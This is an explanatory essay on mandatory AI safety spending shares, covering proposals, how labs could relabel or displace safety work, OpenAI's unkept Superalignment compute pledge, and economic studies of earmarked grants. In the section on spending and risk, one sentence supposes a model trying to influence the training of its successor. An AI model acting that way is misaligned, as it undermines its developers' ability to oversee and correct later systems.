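# Required spending shares for AI safety: when they add real effort and when they relabel or displace it

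## What is proposed, and how a required share can fail

A required spending share for AI safety is a rule that an AI developer must devote at least a fixed fraction of some total to safety work. The total could be the company's research and development (R&D) budget, its revenue, or its compute, the computing power it uses to train and run AI models. Safety work covers research into why models pursue goals their makers did not intend, tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and systems that monitor for misuse. Supporters of a required share think developers spend far too little on safety work compared with what they spend on making models more capable. Other fields, including health insurance and genome research, have similar required shares, and researchers have studied what happened to the money in several of them.

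Any rule of this kind sets a *safety floor*. The *base* is the total on which the regulator calculates the share, and *counted spending is* whatever the regulator accepts towards it. Where the base is compute, the counted part is *safety compute*, which is computing power for safety research or safeguards, as the rule defines it. Most problems with safety floors come from what goes into the base and what the regulator counts.

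### The proposals

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, wrote the paper with 23 co-authors, including Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman. It came out in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The paper cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, so a third would have been a very large increase.

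Bengio and colleagues described a third as comparable to what the companies and funders were spending on AI capabilities. This is slightly odd, because if safety takes a third and capabilities take about the same, the remaining third must go to something else, which they did not specify. Their list of qualifying work is also wide. It includes interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model), tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse, but also robustness, which means that a system behaves predictably in new situations, and methods to reduce bias. A company with products to sell would pay for some of this anyway. These are not flaws in an appeal, but if the list were in a statute, a company's lawyers would go through it line by line. Bengio and colleagues did not propose the share as a statute, and in their section on regulation they asked for other measures,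 such as mandatory risk assessments and "safety cases", in which the developer has to show that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

The proposals of 2026 moved from money to compute, and from a third to about a quarter. OpenAI had already pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which this forecasting group published in August 2026, suggests that the US government require companies to spend, for example, 25% of their compute on safety research that they publish and 70% on outside customers. In November a writer on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asked for the same quarter once models reach a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. (GPT-6 Astra, which ptd gives as the strongest public model at the time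 of a major hack earlier in the year, stood at 169.)

The change of unit from money to compute matters because a lab can hire researchers with money but not with compute. Bengio and colleagues wrote that training bigger models with more computing power would not be enough to solve the open problems in safety, which needed dedicated research and engineering. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that some safety research needs a lot of compute, as does monitoring models while they run. Both can be true, but a lab short of people with good ideas could meet a compute minimum more easily than a spending minimum, by running larger experiments.

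The proposed percentages are weakly justified, because no proposal derives its number from an estimate of how much danger a unit of safety work removes. Bengio and colleagues matched safety funding to capability funding. The AI Futures Project offered 25% as an example for regulators to adjust. ptd took the midpoint of the 20 to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety, and conceded that the figure was "obviously, not enough".

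Some related proposals set no minimum share for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that goes to capability research, at 15% in one version, and letting companies use the rest for customers, safety or other purposes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes waiting until automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, then using incentives to move resources to safety research or wider use of existing models.

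### The legal position

As of early December 2026, no law or pending bill anywhere appears to set a minimum share of spending or compute for AI safety. American state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, so an obscure exception could exist.

Legislators have mostly passed rules about paperwork and disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine sets of rules for the most advanced models up to June 2026. They include six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and the commitments that 20 companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024. Four duties recur throughout: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. None of these duties specifies how much to spend, so a company can satisfy them with a large safety team or a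 small one.

Legislators have found it hard to pass even a requirement for outside audits. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 required the use of outside evaluators, but both bills lost that requirement before the governors signed them. Illinois kept one in its S.B. 315. In CSIS's reading of the whole record, the more demanding bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. A rule that dictates how a company divides its budget would be more demanding than an audit, so its supporters can take little encouragement from this record.

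The federal proposals are similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire a licensed auditor every six months. It would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That ban would probably cover a state minimum for safety spending. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were instead debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Those steps might be expensive, but the duty would not set how much developers must spend.

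California has come closest with the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the leading developers would have to report every month how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of compute used for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors, and a state office would review the cap every quarter. As reported, the cap limits only that activity, so a company could comply by using all the freed compute to serve paying customers, without adding any to safety. However, the monthly reports would give a regulator the figures it would need to enforce a minimum share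 for safety later.

### What a percentage leaves out

If a legislature did pass a spending floor, its effect on the amount of safety work would depend on whether the floor required more than a company would otherwise spend, whether the work counted toward it was really safety work, and what the company gave up to do that work.

A *binding floor* is one set above what the organisation would have spent anyway. Whether a floor binds depends partly on how the safety share is defined. Larsen and Dean give a made-up example of how a company might disclose its compute: 64% for capability research, 4% for research with little effect on capabilities, 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse, 21% for customers and 7% idle. This company's safety share is 4% if only research counts and 8% if the classifiers count too. If the legislature also excludes customer use and idle chips from the total, the share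 becomes 8 out of 72, or 11%. A 10% floor would therefore bind under the first two definitions but not the third, even though the company's work is the same under all three.

A company can fill a gap in its safety figures in two ways without doing anything new. *Relabelling* means counting other work as safety work. *Substitution* means meeting the required share with real safety work that the company would have paid for anyway. An auditor with a good definition of safety work could catch relabelling. Substitution is harder to catch because inspecting the work can't show whether the company would have done it without the rule.

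A company can relabel research without lying. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. For example, a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably plausibly makes the model safer and certainly makes it easier to sell. Economists would call the second effect a *capability spillover*, the gain in AI capability that safety work produces as a side effect. Larsen and Dean would class the whole project as capability work, as they do anything that improves capabilities. Under the broad list of Bengio and colleagues, the company could fairly argue that all of it counts as safety.

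The effect of a required share also depends on where the money or compute came from. *Fungibility* is the ease with which money or compute given for one purpose frees the same amount for another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. In a fully fungible pool, a rule that earmarks some chips for safety may only let the developer reassign other chips that safety researchers were already using. The displacement is not always complete. Economists who study grants have found a *flypaper effect*, in which grant money tends to stay where it is first put more than simple theory predicts.

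The quotation comes from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a mathematical model of a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Every additional chip for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking chips from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one, but it also prolongs the lab's exposure to the risks of its existing models and makes customers wait longer for better ones. Gan compares the two sources by the services customers lose for a given reduction in risk. According to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and at that level customers lose less for the same reduction in risk if the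 chips come from capability research.

Gan's model leaves out a third source, other safety work. A company might find resources for its counted research by cutting the security staff who guard its models against theft, or the informal checks that engineers made because they thought them worthwhile. This is *crowding out*, a fall in other useful work or voluntary effort caused by the requirement. It does the most harm when the rule doesn't count valuable safety work.

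### A worked example

One ratio ties these questions together. *Additionality* is the new real safety effort divided by the rise in spending that the rule demanded. Write *f* for the required share, *B* for the base and *C* for the spending that counted before the rule. The company must then show a rise of

$$D = fB - C.$$

It can fill *D* with relabelled work *L*, substituted work *S* and new work *N*, so that *D* = *L* + *S* + *N*. If it also lets other useful safety work shrink by an amount *X*, then

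$$\text{Additionality} = \frac{N - X}{D}.$$

Suppose a lab has an R&D budget of 100. It does 10 units of real safety work, but only 6 count as safety spending because product teams do the other 4 under different budget headings. If a law requires the lab to spend at least 25% of its R&D budget on safety, the lab must find another 19 units to report.

The company relabels 8 units of ordinary pre-release software testing as safety work. It also starts counting 3 of the 4 units of safety work its product teams were already doing. It fills the remaining 8 units with new safety work, funded from its capability budget. Additionality is 8/19, or 42%, and real safety work rises from 10 units to 18.

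The lab now does 80% more safety work than before, which is a decent result. But its published safety share more than quadrupled, from 6% to 25%, so the published figures greatly overstate the increase. One unit of safety work in the product teams is still uncounted. If a manager cuts that unit to help pay for the rest, additionality falls to 7/19, or 37%, while the published share stays at 25%.

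Now suppose the lab moves 20 units of its budget outside the base before accountants calculate the floor. It might shift a model-training team into a subsidiary, or book some data-centre costs as operations. Assume that none of the 20 is safety work and that everyone involved carries on as before. The base is now 80 and the floor is 20, so the lab has to find only 14 more units. The relabelled testing and the newly counted work still supply 11 of them at almost no cost, so new work drops to 3 units.

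| | Whole budget in the base | 20 units moved out |
|---|---|---|
| Actual R&D spending | 100 | 100 |
| Base | 100 | 80 |
| Floor at 25% | 25 | 20 |
| Counted before the rule | 6 | 6 |
| Rise the lab must show | 19 | 14 |
| Relabelled testing | 8 | 8 |
| Existing safety work, newly counted | 3 | 3 |
| New safety work | 8 | 3 |
| Real safety work in total | 18 | 13 |
| Additionality | 42% | 21% |
| Reported share | 25% | 25% |

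Each unit that leaves the base lowers the floor by only a quarter of a unit, but the whole reduction comes out of new work, the only item on the list that costs the lab anything. If the lab moved 32 units instead of 20, the new work would disappear. The ratio also overstates the lab's new effort, because the required rise has shrunk along with the base. Measured against the original 19 units, the 3 units of new work come to 16%.

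The reported share is 25% in both versions because it is counted spending divided by the base, and the lab has some control over both numbers. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic would approve 25 out of 100 in one case and 20 out of 80 in the other. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would need the group's total R&D spending, a clear distinction between safety tests and ordinary tests, and a record of what the product teams were doing before the law. Even then, the auditor would not know what the lab would have spent without the law. The example assumes it would have stayed at 10 units. If it had planned to go to 15 anyway, 5 of the 8 "new" units are substitution too, and additionality in the first version is 3/19, or 16%.

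How much new work a floor produces depends on how high it is. This lab can count 11 more units toward the floor without doing any new safety work, on top of the 6 it already counts, so any floor up to 17% would produce no new work. The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked for would require a rise of about 27 units. The lab would then have to do about 16 units of new work, and additionality would be about 60%. But a higher floor also gives the lab more reason to look for ways to comply without new work, and it might find more than 11 units.

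### Spending and risk

Even an additionality of 100% would mean only that the lab did more safety work. The danger from its models might not fall in proportion to the spending. Bengio and colleagues themselves acknowledged that technical work might not solve the main problems in time.

Gan's model gives some idea of how loose the connection could be. In it, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so compute used early protects more than the same compute used late. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a programme that takes compute from customers and uses relatively more of it early lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the programme lowers it to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how safety research works that nobody has measured. If much of the progress in safety would come without dedicated compute, extra compute reduces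 risk relatively little. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share in advance has little downside in the cases tested, unless the safety work also advances capability. If those spillovers are large, part of the lab's reported safety spending brings more dangerous models closer.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this about its own plan. It calls compute shares an imperfect proxy for the real goal, which is lower risk, and would eventually prefer to limit each company's risk directly, with outside assessors estimating it. It starts with shares because an inspector can count chip-hours, while estimating the chance of disaster takes judgement, and companies would pressure whoever made the estimate. That is a fair argument for counting inputs at first, but a floor gives no credit for some of the most useful things a lab can do. If staff catch a model trying to influence the training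 of its successor, withdrawing the model from internal use until they have a remedy could lower the risk more than a year of research would, but it would add almost nothing to the lab's counted spending.

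## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

Although no law required it, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said on 5 July 2023 that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. Ten months later it closed the main team doing this research. People who knew the team's work told reporters that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

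### The promise and the end of the team

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which also announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI by mid-2027. Compute was central to its plan, which was mainly to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

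In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Later that month Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), in which about six people familiar with the team said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its total use never came near the promised level. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

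Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said its actual resources were between 1 and 2% of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

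Most of this is anonymous testimony. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The team had only about 25 people, so some of his six sources may also be among The New Yorker's four. But two former members have spoken under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there had been "a decision to not keep that commitment". Aschenbrenner had a grievance against the company, but his account agrees with the others on this point. Neither named account confirms the figure of 1 to 2%, which comes from The New Yorker's four anonymous sources.

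OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. It disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. Its main reply came in 2024, when it told a group of senators that it was keeping the promise and that the promise had never been to one team. Whether that defence is fair depends on the wording of the pledge.

### What the wording allowed

OpenAI pledged a fifth of a fixed amount of compute. Leike told the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview two weeks after the announcement, that the compute "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus everything it had already ordered. Chips ordered later would not count. Many people missed this. The interviewer himself introduced the pledge as over 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, without mentioning a date.

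The pledge also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in year four. To see how much these schedules differ, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of computing in a year, and the company's total compute doubles every year after that. The table shows what safety researchers would get each year, with their share of the company's total in brackets.

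| Year | Company's total compute | 20% of the base each year | 5% of the base each year | Mostly in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 2 (2%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| All four years | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

OpenAI could defend any of the three schedules as 20% over four years, but the most generous one provides four times as much compute as the others. A fifth of each year's actual total would have come to 300 units, nearly four times as much as the most generous schedule.

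Doubling is a cautious assumption. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports that the company's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. A fifth of 0.2 GW is 0.04 GW, which is about 7% of the 2024 figure and 2% of the 2025 figure. These percentages are only a rough guide to the pledge, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* dates the first two figures to the end of their respective years, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it had on order in July 2023.

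Electrical power also understates the growth, since newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year once better hardware is included. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute that starts as a fifth of the total falls to 5% after one year and just over 1% after two. The share should be even smaller by now, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

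The pledge looked enormous in 2023, but OpenAI could now keep it with a small share of its compute. If it had given safety researchers nothing for three years, it could still deliver the 20 units of the smaller schedules in the final year, using about 2% of its 2025 capacity. The full 80 units would take about 8%. The four years run until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI has not broken the pledge yet.

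The reported 1 to 2% could be the start of such a late schedule. The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's growing compute, so it has to be converted to a share of the frozen base. If the total had already doubled by spring 2024, 2% of it would equal 4% of the base, below the 5% schedule but above the early years of the late one. There is also a decent research argument for waiting. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think any existing method was ready to run at scale, and a team that starts with small experiments may not be able to use a fifth of a large company's chips in its first year.

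This is hard to believe as an account of OpenAI's intentions because managers were refusing the team's requests for more chips. If they had been holding compute back for a larger effort later, they could have told the team so, and Murati would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic. Delay also does harm if early safety research protects against all later risks, as Gan's model assumes. The most reasonable conclusion is that OpenAI broke the promise as its own researchers understood it, but left the wording loose enough to claim otherwise.

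One advantage of the frozen base is that a company cannot shrink it later by moving a team into a subsidiary or renaming a budget. If OpenAI had published the size of that base in July 2023, along with a number of chip-hours for each year, outsiders would have had a simple quantity to check. OpenAI would also have needed to specify the chips, because an hour on an old chip does much less computing than an hour on a new one, and a company that counts only hours can fill a safety share with unwanted old chips.

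### Why the team could not get the chips

OpenAI's pledge covered four years, but the company allocated compute every quarter. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had to get its share through that process, like other teams. Keeping the pledge would therefore have depended on sixteen quarterly decisions, and nothing in the reports suggests that the pledge took priority in any of them.

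Researchers who needed more between these decisions could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new projects. Senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, the sources said. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune. Each refusal could have seemed reasonable by itself, since chips were scarce and another project would always have had a more immediate use for them. Enough such refusals would break the pledge without anyone deciding to break it, although Aschenbrenner describes an actual decision.

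The team also depended on Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources described him as the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said access got worse after he was gone, but one said the team had had these problems from the start.

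If the shortage began in November, the pledge failed because of an unusual boardroom crisis, and another company might have kept it. If it began in July, even a co-founder with a seat on the board could not get the promised chips through the normal process. Murati's reported remark fits the July account better. Both accounts could be partly true if the team was short of compute all along and lost its last way to complain when Sutskever left. In either case, the team had no rule to appeal to, and without a schedule it couldn't show that it was behind.

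### Whether other teams' work should count

OpenAI's defence is that critics measured the wrong thing, because its pledge covered safety efforts across the company. On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company continued to uphold the commitment and that it had always had this company-wide scope. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", and added that it had said so the previous July (NDTV, 2024).

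Part of this is right, because the original announcement said that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", including teams that would scale up the new methods. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023), Leike described the compute as going to his team's effort "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He told 80,000 Hours more clearly that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". So the evidence that Superalignment got 1 or 2% does not prove that the whole company used only that share on the problem.

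But the announcement was much less flexible about the kind of work that counted. It said the new team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on making current models safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. A test that compared methods for supervising superhuman systems would therefore count toward the pledge whichever team ran it, but a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a fraudster would not. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" covers both. He presented the pledge as unchanged, but his wording widened its purpose and made work that OpenAI already had to do for its products look like part of the fifth.

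The wider definition would make a large difference today. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute it used (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead applied to a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, it would use 0.038 GW, almost a fifth of the 2023 figure. The monitoring may well prevent serious harm, but it differs from the research that OpenAI promised to fund, and a company that runs powerful models might pay for it without any pledge.

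Safety research at OpenAI continued after the team closed. An employee who posts as roon replied to The New Yorker's article that the alignment team was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company, and that its work was as relevant to extreme risks as Superalignment's had been. thezvi answers that most of this work is aimed at current or near-future systems. Because roon works on the team and gave no figures, the claim is weak evidence of how much compute the team gets, but it is a reason not to assume that the share has stayed at 1 or 2%. There is still no public record of how much compute went to each kind of work.

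### From a pledge to a law

A legislature that copied the wording of OpenAI's pledge into a statute would have trouble enforcing it. The regulator would not know the total compute from which the fifth was to be taken, could not say which teams' work counted, and might have to wait until July 2027 to bring a case. These faults are fairly easy to fix on paper. The AI Futures Project suggests 25% of a company's compute with no cut-off date, so the required amount would grow as the company grew. A law could also set a minimum for every quarter and name the official who settles disputes over what counts.

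The case is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it faced penalties. OpenAI could refuse its researchers' requests with few immediate consequences, so it had no need to relabel anything until reporters and senators asked questions. A company that risked a fine would have more reason to supply the chips, but also to stretch the definition of safety. A law could also require the same sacrifice from every lab, whereas a lab that keeps a voluntary pledge gives up chips while its rivals keep theirs.

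The reports also don't show that the pledge achieved nothing. Leike said in 2023 that it was far more than a threefold increase on OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, so the earlier level must have been well below 7% of the base. The team's 1 or 2% could have been more than alignment researchers had before, or about the same. Aschenbrenner said the pledge was also how OpenAI recruited many researchers, and Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool". Some of those researchers might otherwise have done safety work at another organisation, which would then have lost them to OpenAI. A legal minimum would probably do less for a company's recruitment, because a company can't stand out by promising what every competitor must do.

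Regular disclosure might have helped even without a penalty. Outsiders learned about the missing compute only in May 2024, after the team was gone. Monthly reports like those in California's new bill, with superintelligence research listed separately, could have made the shortfall public by autumn 2023, while Sutskever was still on the board.

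## Grants for schools and roads

OpenAI's pledge had no auditor and no penalty. Governments have long used auditors and penalties when they give other governments money for a fixed purpose, and economists have studied the effects. Most of these studies are American, and they cover federal grants for the schooling of poor children, federal highway grants, and state lotteries whose profits go to schools. Estimates of how much a one-dollar grant adds to spending on its purpose range from about nothing to well over a dollar.

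### Why an earmarked grant can work like cash

David Bradford and Wallace Oates set out the standard argument in 1971. In a hypothetical town, residents earn a total of $100 million a year and vote to spend 8% of whatever they have on schools, so the town raises $8 million in school taxes. The federal government then gives the town $1 million on the condition that the money goes to schools.

The town already spends more than $1 million on schools, so it can meet the condition by paying some of its existing teachers from the grant. That frees $1 million of local tax money, and the residents are as well off as if they had received $1 million in cash. With $101 million at their disposal, they want to spend $8.08 million on schools, which requires only $7.08 million in tax. School spending has risen by $80,000 and taxes have fallen by $920,000, even though an auditor could trace every federal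 dollar to a teacher's salary.

Economists call the $80,000 an income effect, because it is the extra schooling people buy when they become richer. Write *Y* for the residents' income, *G* for the grant and *m* for the share they like to spend on schools. School spending is then

$$E = \max\{\,m(Y+G),\; G\,\}.$$

The condition on the grant only matters if *G* is the larger of the two, which in this town means a grant above about $8.7 million. If the town received $9 million, its residents would prefer to spend $8.72 million on schools but would have to spend the full $9 million. School spending would still rise by only $1 million, because the town would abolish its school tax. With no tax left to cut, each further dollar of grant would add a dollar to school spending.

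A matching grant works differently because it lowers the price of schooling. Suppose the federal government adds $1 for every $8 the town raises, so a dollar of schooling costs residents 89 cents. If they keep putting $8 million of their own into schools, the town receives $1 million and spends $9 million. The federal government pays the same as before, but school spending rises by $1 million instead of $80,000, because a town that cut its school tax would lose part of the grant. Real residents might respond more or less strongly to the lower price. Many matching grants also have a ceiling, and a town that would have passed it anyway receives a fixed sum, so the first argument applies again.

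### The flypaper effect

When residents' income rises by one dollar, most American states spend 5 to 10 cents more, so an unconditional grant of one dollar should have the same effect. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reviews studies that found much larger increases in spending, in some cases nearly the full dollar. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect because the money "sticks where it hits".

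Some of this may be a mistake by researchers. In *The Flypaper Effect*, Inman (2008) points out that researchers may have treated matching grants as fixed sums, or overlooked that places with large grants often favor public spending. Citizens may also fail to notice a grant and so never ask for a tax cut. Inman prefers a political explanation, in which elected officials decide how to use the grant and have different incentives from the average taxpayer.

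Other economists think a sensible government would spend more out of a grant than out of an equal rise in local incomes. Raising a dollar in tax costs residents more than a dollar, since someone has to collect it and people change their behaviour to avoid it. A grant arrives without those costs. Aragon (2009), in *The flypaper effect revisited*, calculates that a tax rate between 8 and 16% would be enough to produce the effect seen in American states and towns. If this is right, the effect should be larger where taxes are higher, and Vegh and Vuletin (2016), in *Unsticking the Flypaper Effect Using Distortionary Taxation*, found that pattern in Argentinian provinces and Brazilian states.

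### Grants for poor pupils

The most thorough studies of a single grant are of Title I, the main federal programme for schools with many poor children. Congress created it in 1965, and it now costs about $19 billion a year. Its effect is hard to measure because poorer districts get larger grants, and poverty also changes how much a district can raise on its own.

Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, got around this problem by using the timing of the census. Grants were based on child poverty counts from 1980 until 1992, and on the 1990 counts from 1993. Poverty in a district changes little from year to year, but its grant could change sharply in 1993 because the new counts reflected ten years of change. That year, a tenth of pupils were in districts that gained $51 or more per pupil, and a tenth were in districts that lost $30 or more. Gordon used the grant formula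 to calculate how much of each district's change came from the new census alone, then followed the budgets of about 7,000 districts for three years.

Each additional dollar of Title I money raised a district's total revenue by 98 cents in the first year. The increase fell to 54 cents after two years and disappeared after three, because local governments were raising about $1.20 less of their own money for each extra grant dollar. The effect on classroom spending fell from $1.40 to 12 cents. A researcher who stopped after one year would have reported an almost perfect flypaper effect, meaning that nearly all the grant money added to the district's revenue. A regulator who judged a minimum safety-spending requirement by the first annual report could make the same error.

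These numbers are imprecise, and Gordon warns against reading the individual coefficients strictly. Her standard error for the third year gives a 95% range from a fall of 96 cents in total revenue to a rise of 88 cents. The results therefore fit complete displacement best, but they do not rule out that half the money added to total revenue.

*Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that each federal dollar raised school spending by 50 cents at the start of the programme. The study covered 910 districts in nine southern states between 1964 and 1969. The first grants depended almost entirely on the number of poor children in the 1960 census, so the study could estimate their effect from how much spending in poorer districts caught up with spending in richer ones when the money arrived. Local revenue fell by 33 cents for each federal dollar, and most of the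 remainder may have gone into buildings, debt repayment or reserves. Based on the usual relation between income and school spending, the expected rise was only 12 to 19 cents.

The effect varied widely between districts. In many parts of the South, the state paid for most schooling and local taxes were tiny, so a district could receive a grant that was large relative to the taxes it might cut. In the quarter of districts where grants were largest relative to local taxes, 88 cents of each dollar went into additional school spending. In the other three quarters, only 21 cents did, an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. That is very close to the simple prediction. The southern districts are probably not an exception to Bradford and Oates, because they seem to have run out of taxes to cut, like the town with the $9 million grant.

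Even when grants raised school spending, the money did not necessarily reach the children it was meant for. Cascio and colleagues found that an additional $100 per pupil lowered the high school dropout rate among white teenagers by about 3.5 percentage points, but found no such effect among black teenagers. Black and white pupils still mostly attended separate schools, and little prevented school boards from spending the grant on white schools. The researchers had no budgets for individual schools, so they offer this only as a possible explanation. A safety floor could fail in a similar way if a lab raised its total safety spending but put the increase into whichever safety work its product managers wanted most.

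Newer data on Title I provide little evidence about whether districts offset the grants they receive. *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (Lee, 2026) compares districts just above and just below a 15% child poverty threshold between 2008 and 2017. Districts above the threshold qualify for an additional grant. Their local revenue was no lower, which Lee takes as a sign that school finance reforms since the late 1990s have made operating budgets harder to cut. Their capital spending was $71 to $85 per pupil lower, and Lee suggests that districts now adjust there because fewer rules cover it. But crossing the threshold brought in only about $8 per pupil, which is too little to replace that much capital spending, so the two groups probably differ in some other way. The 95% range for local revenue, from $141 lower to $227 higher, is also far too wide to show whether districts offset a grant of that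 size.

### Grants for highways

The dispute over roads concerns which states get the money. A state whose voters want highways may elect representatives who are good at winning highway grants, but it would spend a lot on roads anyway. Anyone who compares grants with spending would then mistake the voters' preference for an effect of the grants. Knight (2002), in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, tried to remove this bias by using only the part of each state's grant that could be predicted from its political power, such as its seats on the congressional transport committees. Knight found that each federal dollar added only about 12 cents to highway spending, because states cut their own spending by the other 88.

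Knight's finding influenced official forecasts for years. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced it with the original data, then changed the analysis one step at a time. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Analysis | Years | Rise in highway spending per grant dollar | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's data and method | 1983–1997 | $0.12 | −$0.70 to $0.94 |
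| Newer data, with controls for national conditions in each year | 1983–1997 | $0.54 | −$0.02 to $1.09 |
| Same method, more years | 1983–2018 | $1.61 | $1.07 to $2.16 |
| Grant formulas replace political power | 1983–2019 | $1.16 | $0.96 to $1.36 |

The first row is not strong evidence that grants do nothing, since its range reaches 94 cents. Political power is also a poor predictor of a state's highway money, which makes estimates based on it unreliable. The formulas that divide most federal highway money among the states predict it much better, and they use road data that are three years old, so a state's current plans can hardly affect them. The last row is therefore the most trustworthy. Leduc and Wilson estimate the effect over six years at about $1.30.

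States normally have to pay 20% of the cost of a federally supported project, which may partly explain how a federal dollar could add more than a dollar of roadwork. An 80-cent grant comes with 20 cents of state money, or $1.25 of roadwork per federal dollar if all of it is new.

However, that can't explain the effect of the Recovery Act, the stimulus law of 2009, because Congress waived the 20% share. States got about $27 billion for highways with few effective restrictions during a budget crisis, and many economists expected them to use it to cover shortfalls elsewhere in their budgets. Leduc and Wilson (2015), in *Are State Governments Roadblocks to Federal Stimulus?*, compared states that received more per resident with states that received less. To rule out the recession's influence on the grants, they predicted each state's share from a highway network that a federal committee had proposed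 in 1944, since states with more miles in that plan still got more money 65 years later. Each grant dollar raised a state's highway spending by about 80 cents in 2010, and by $2 to $3 in total by 2012.

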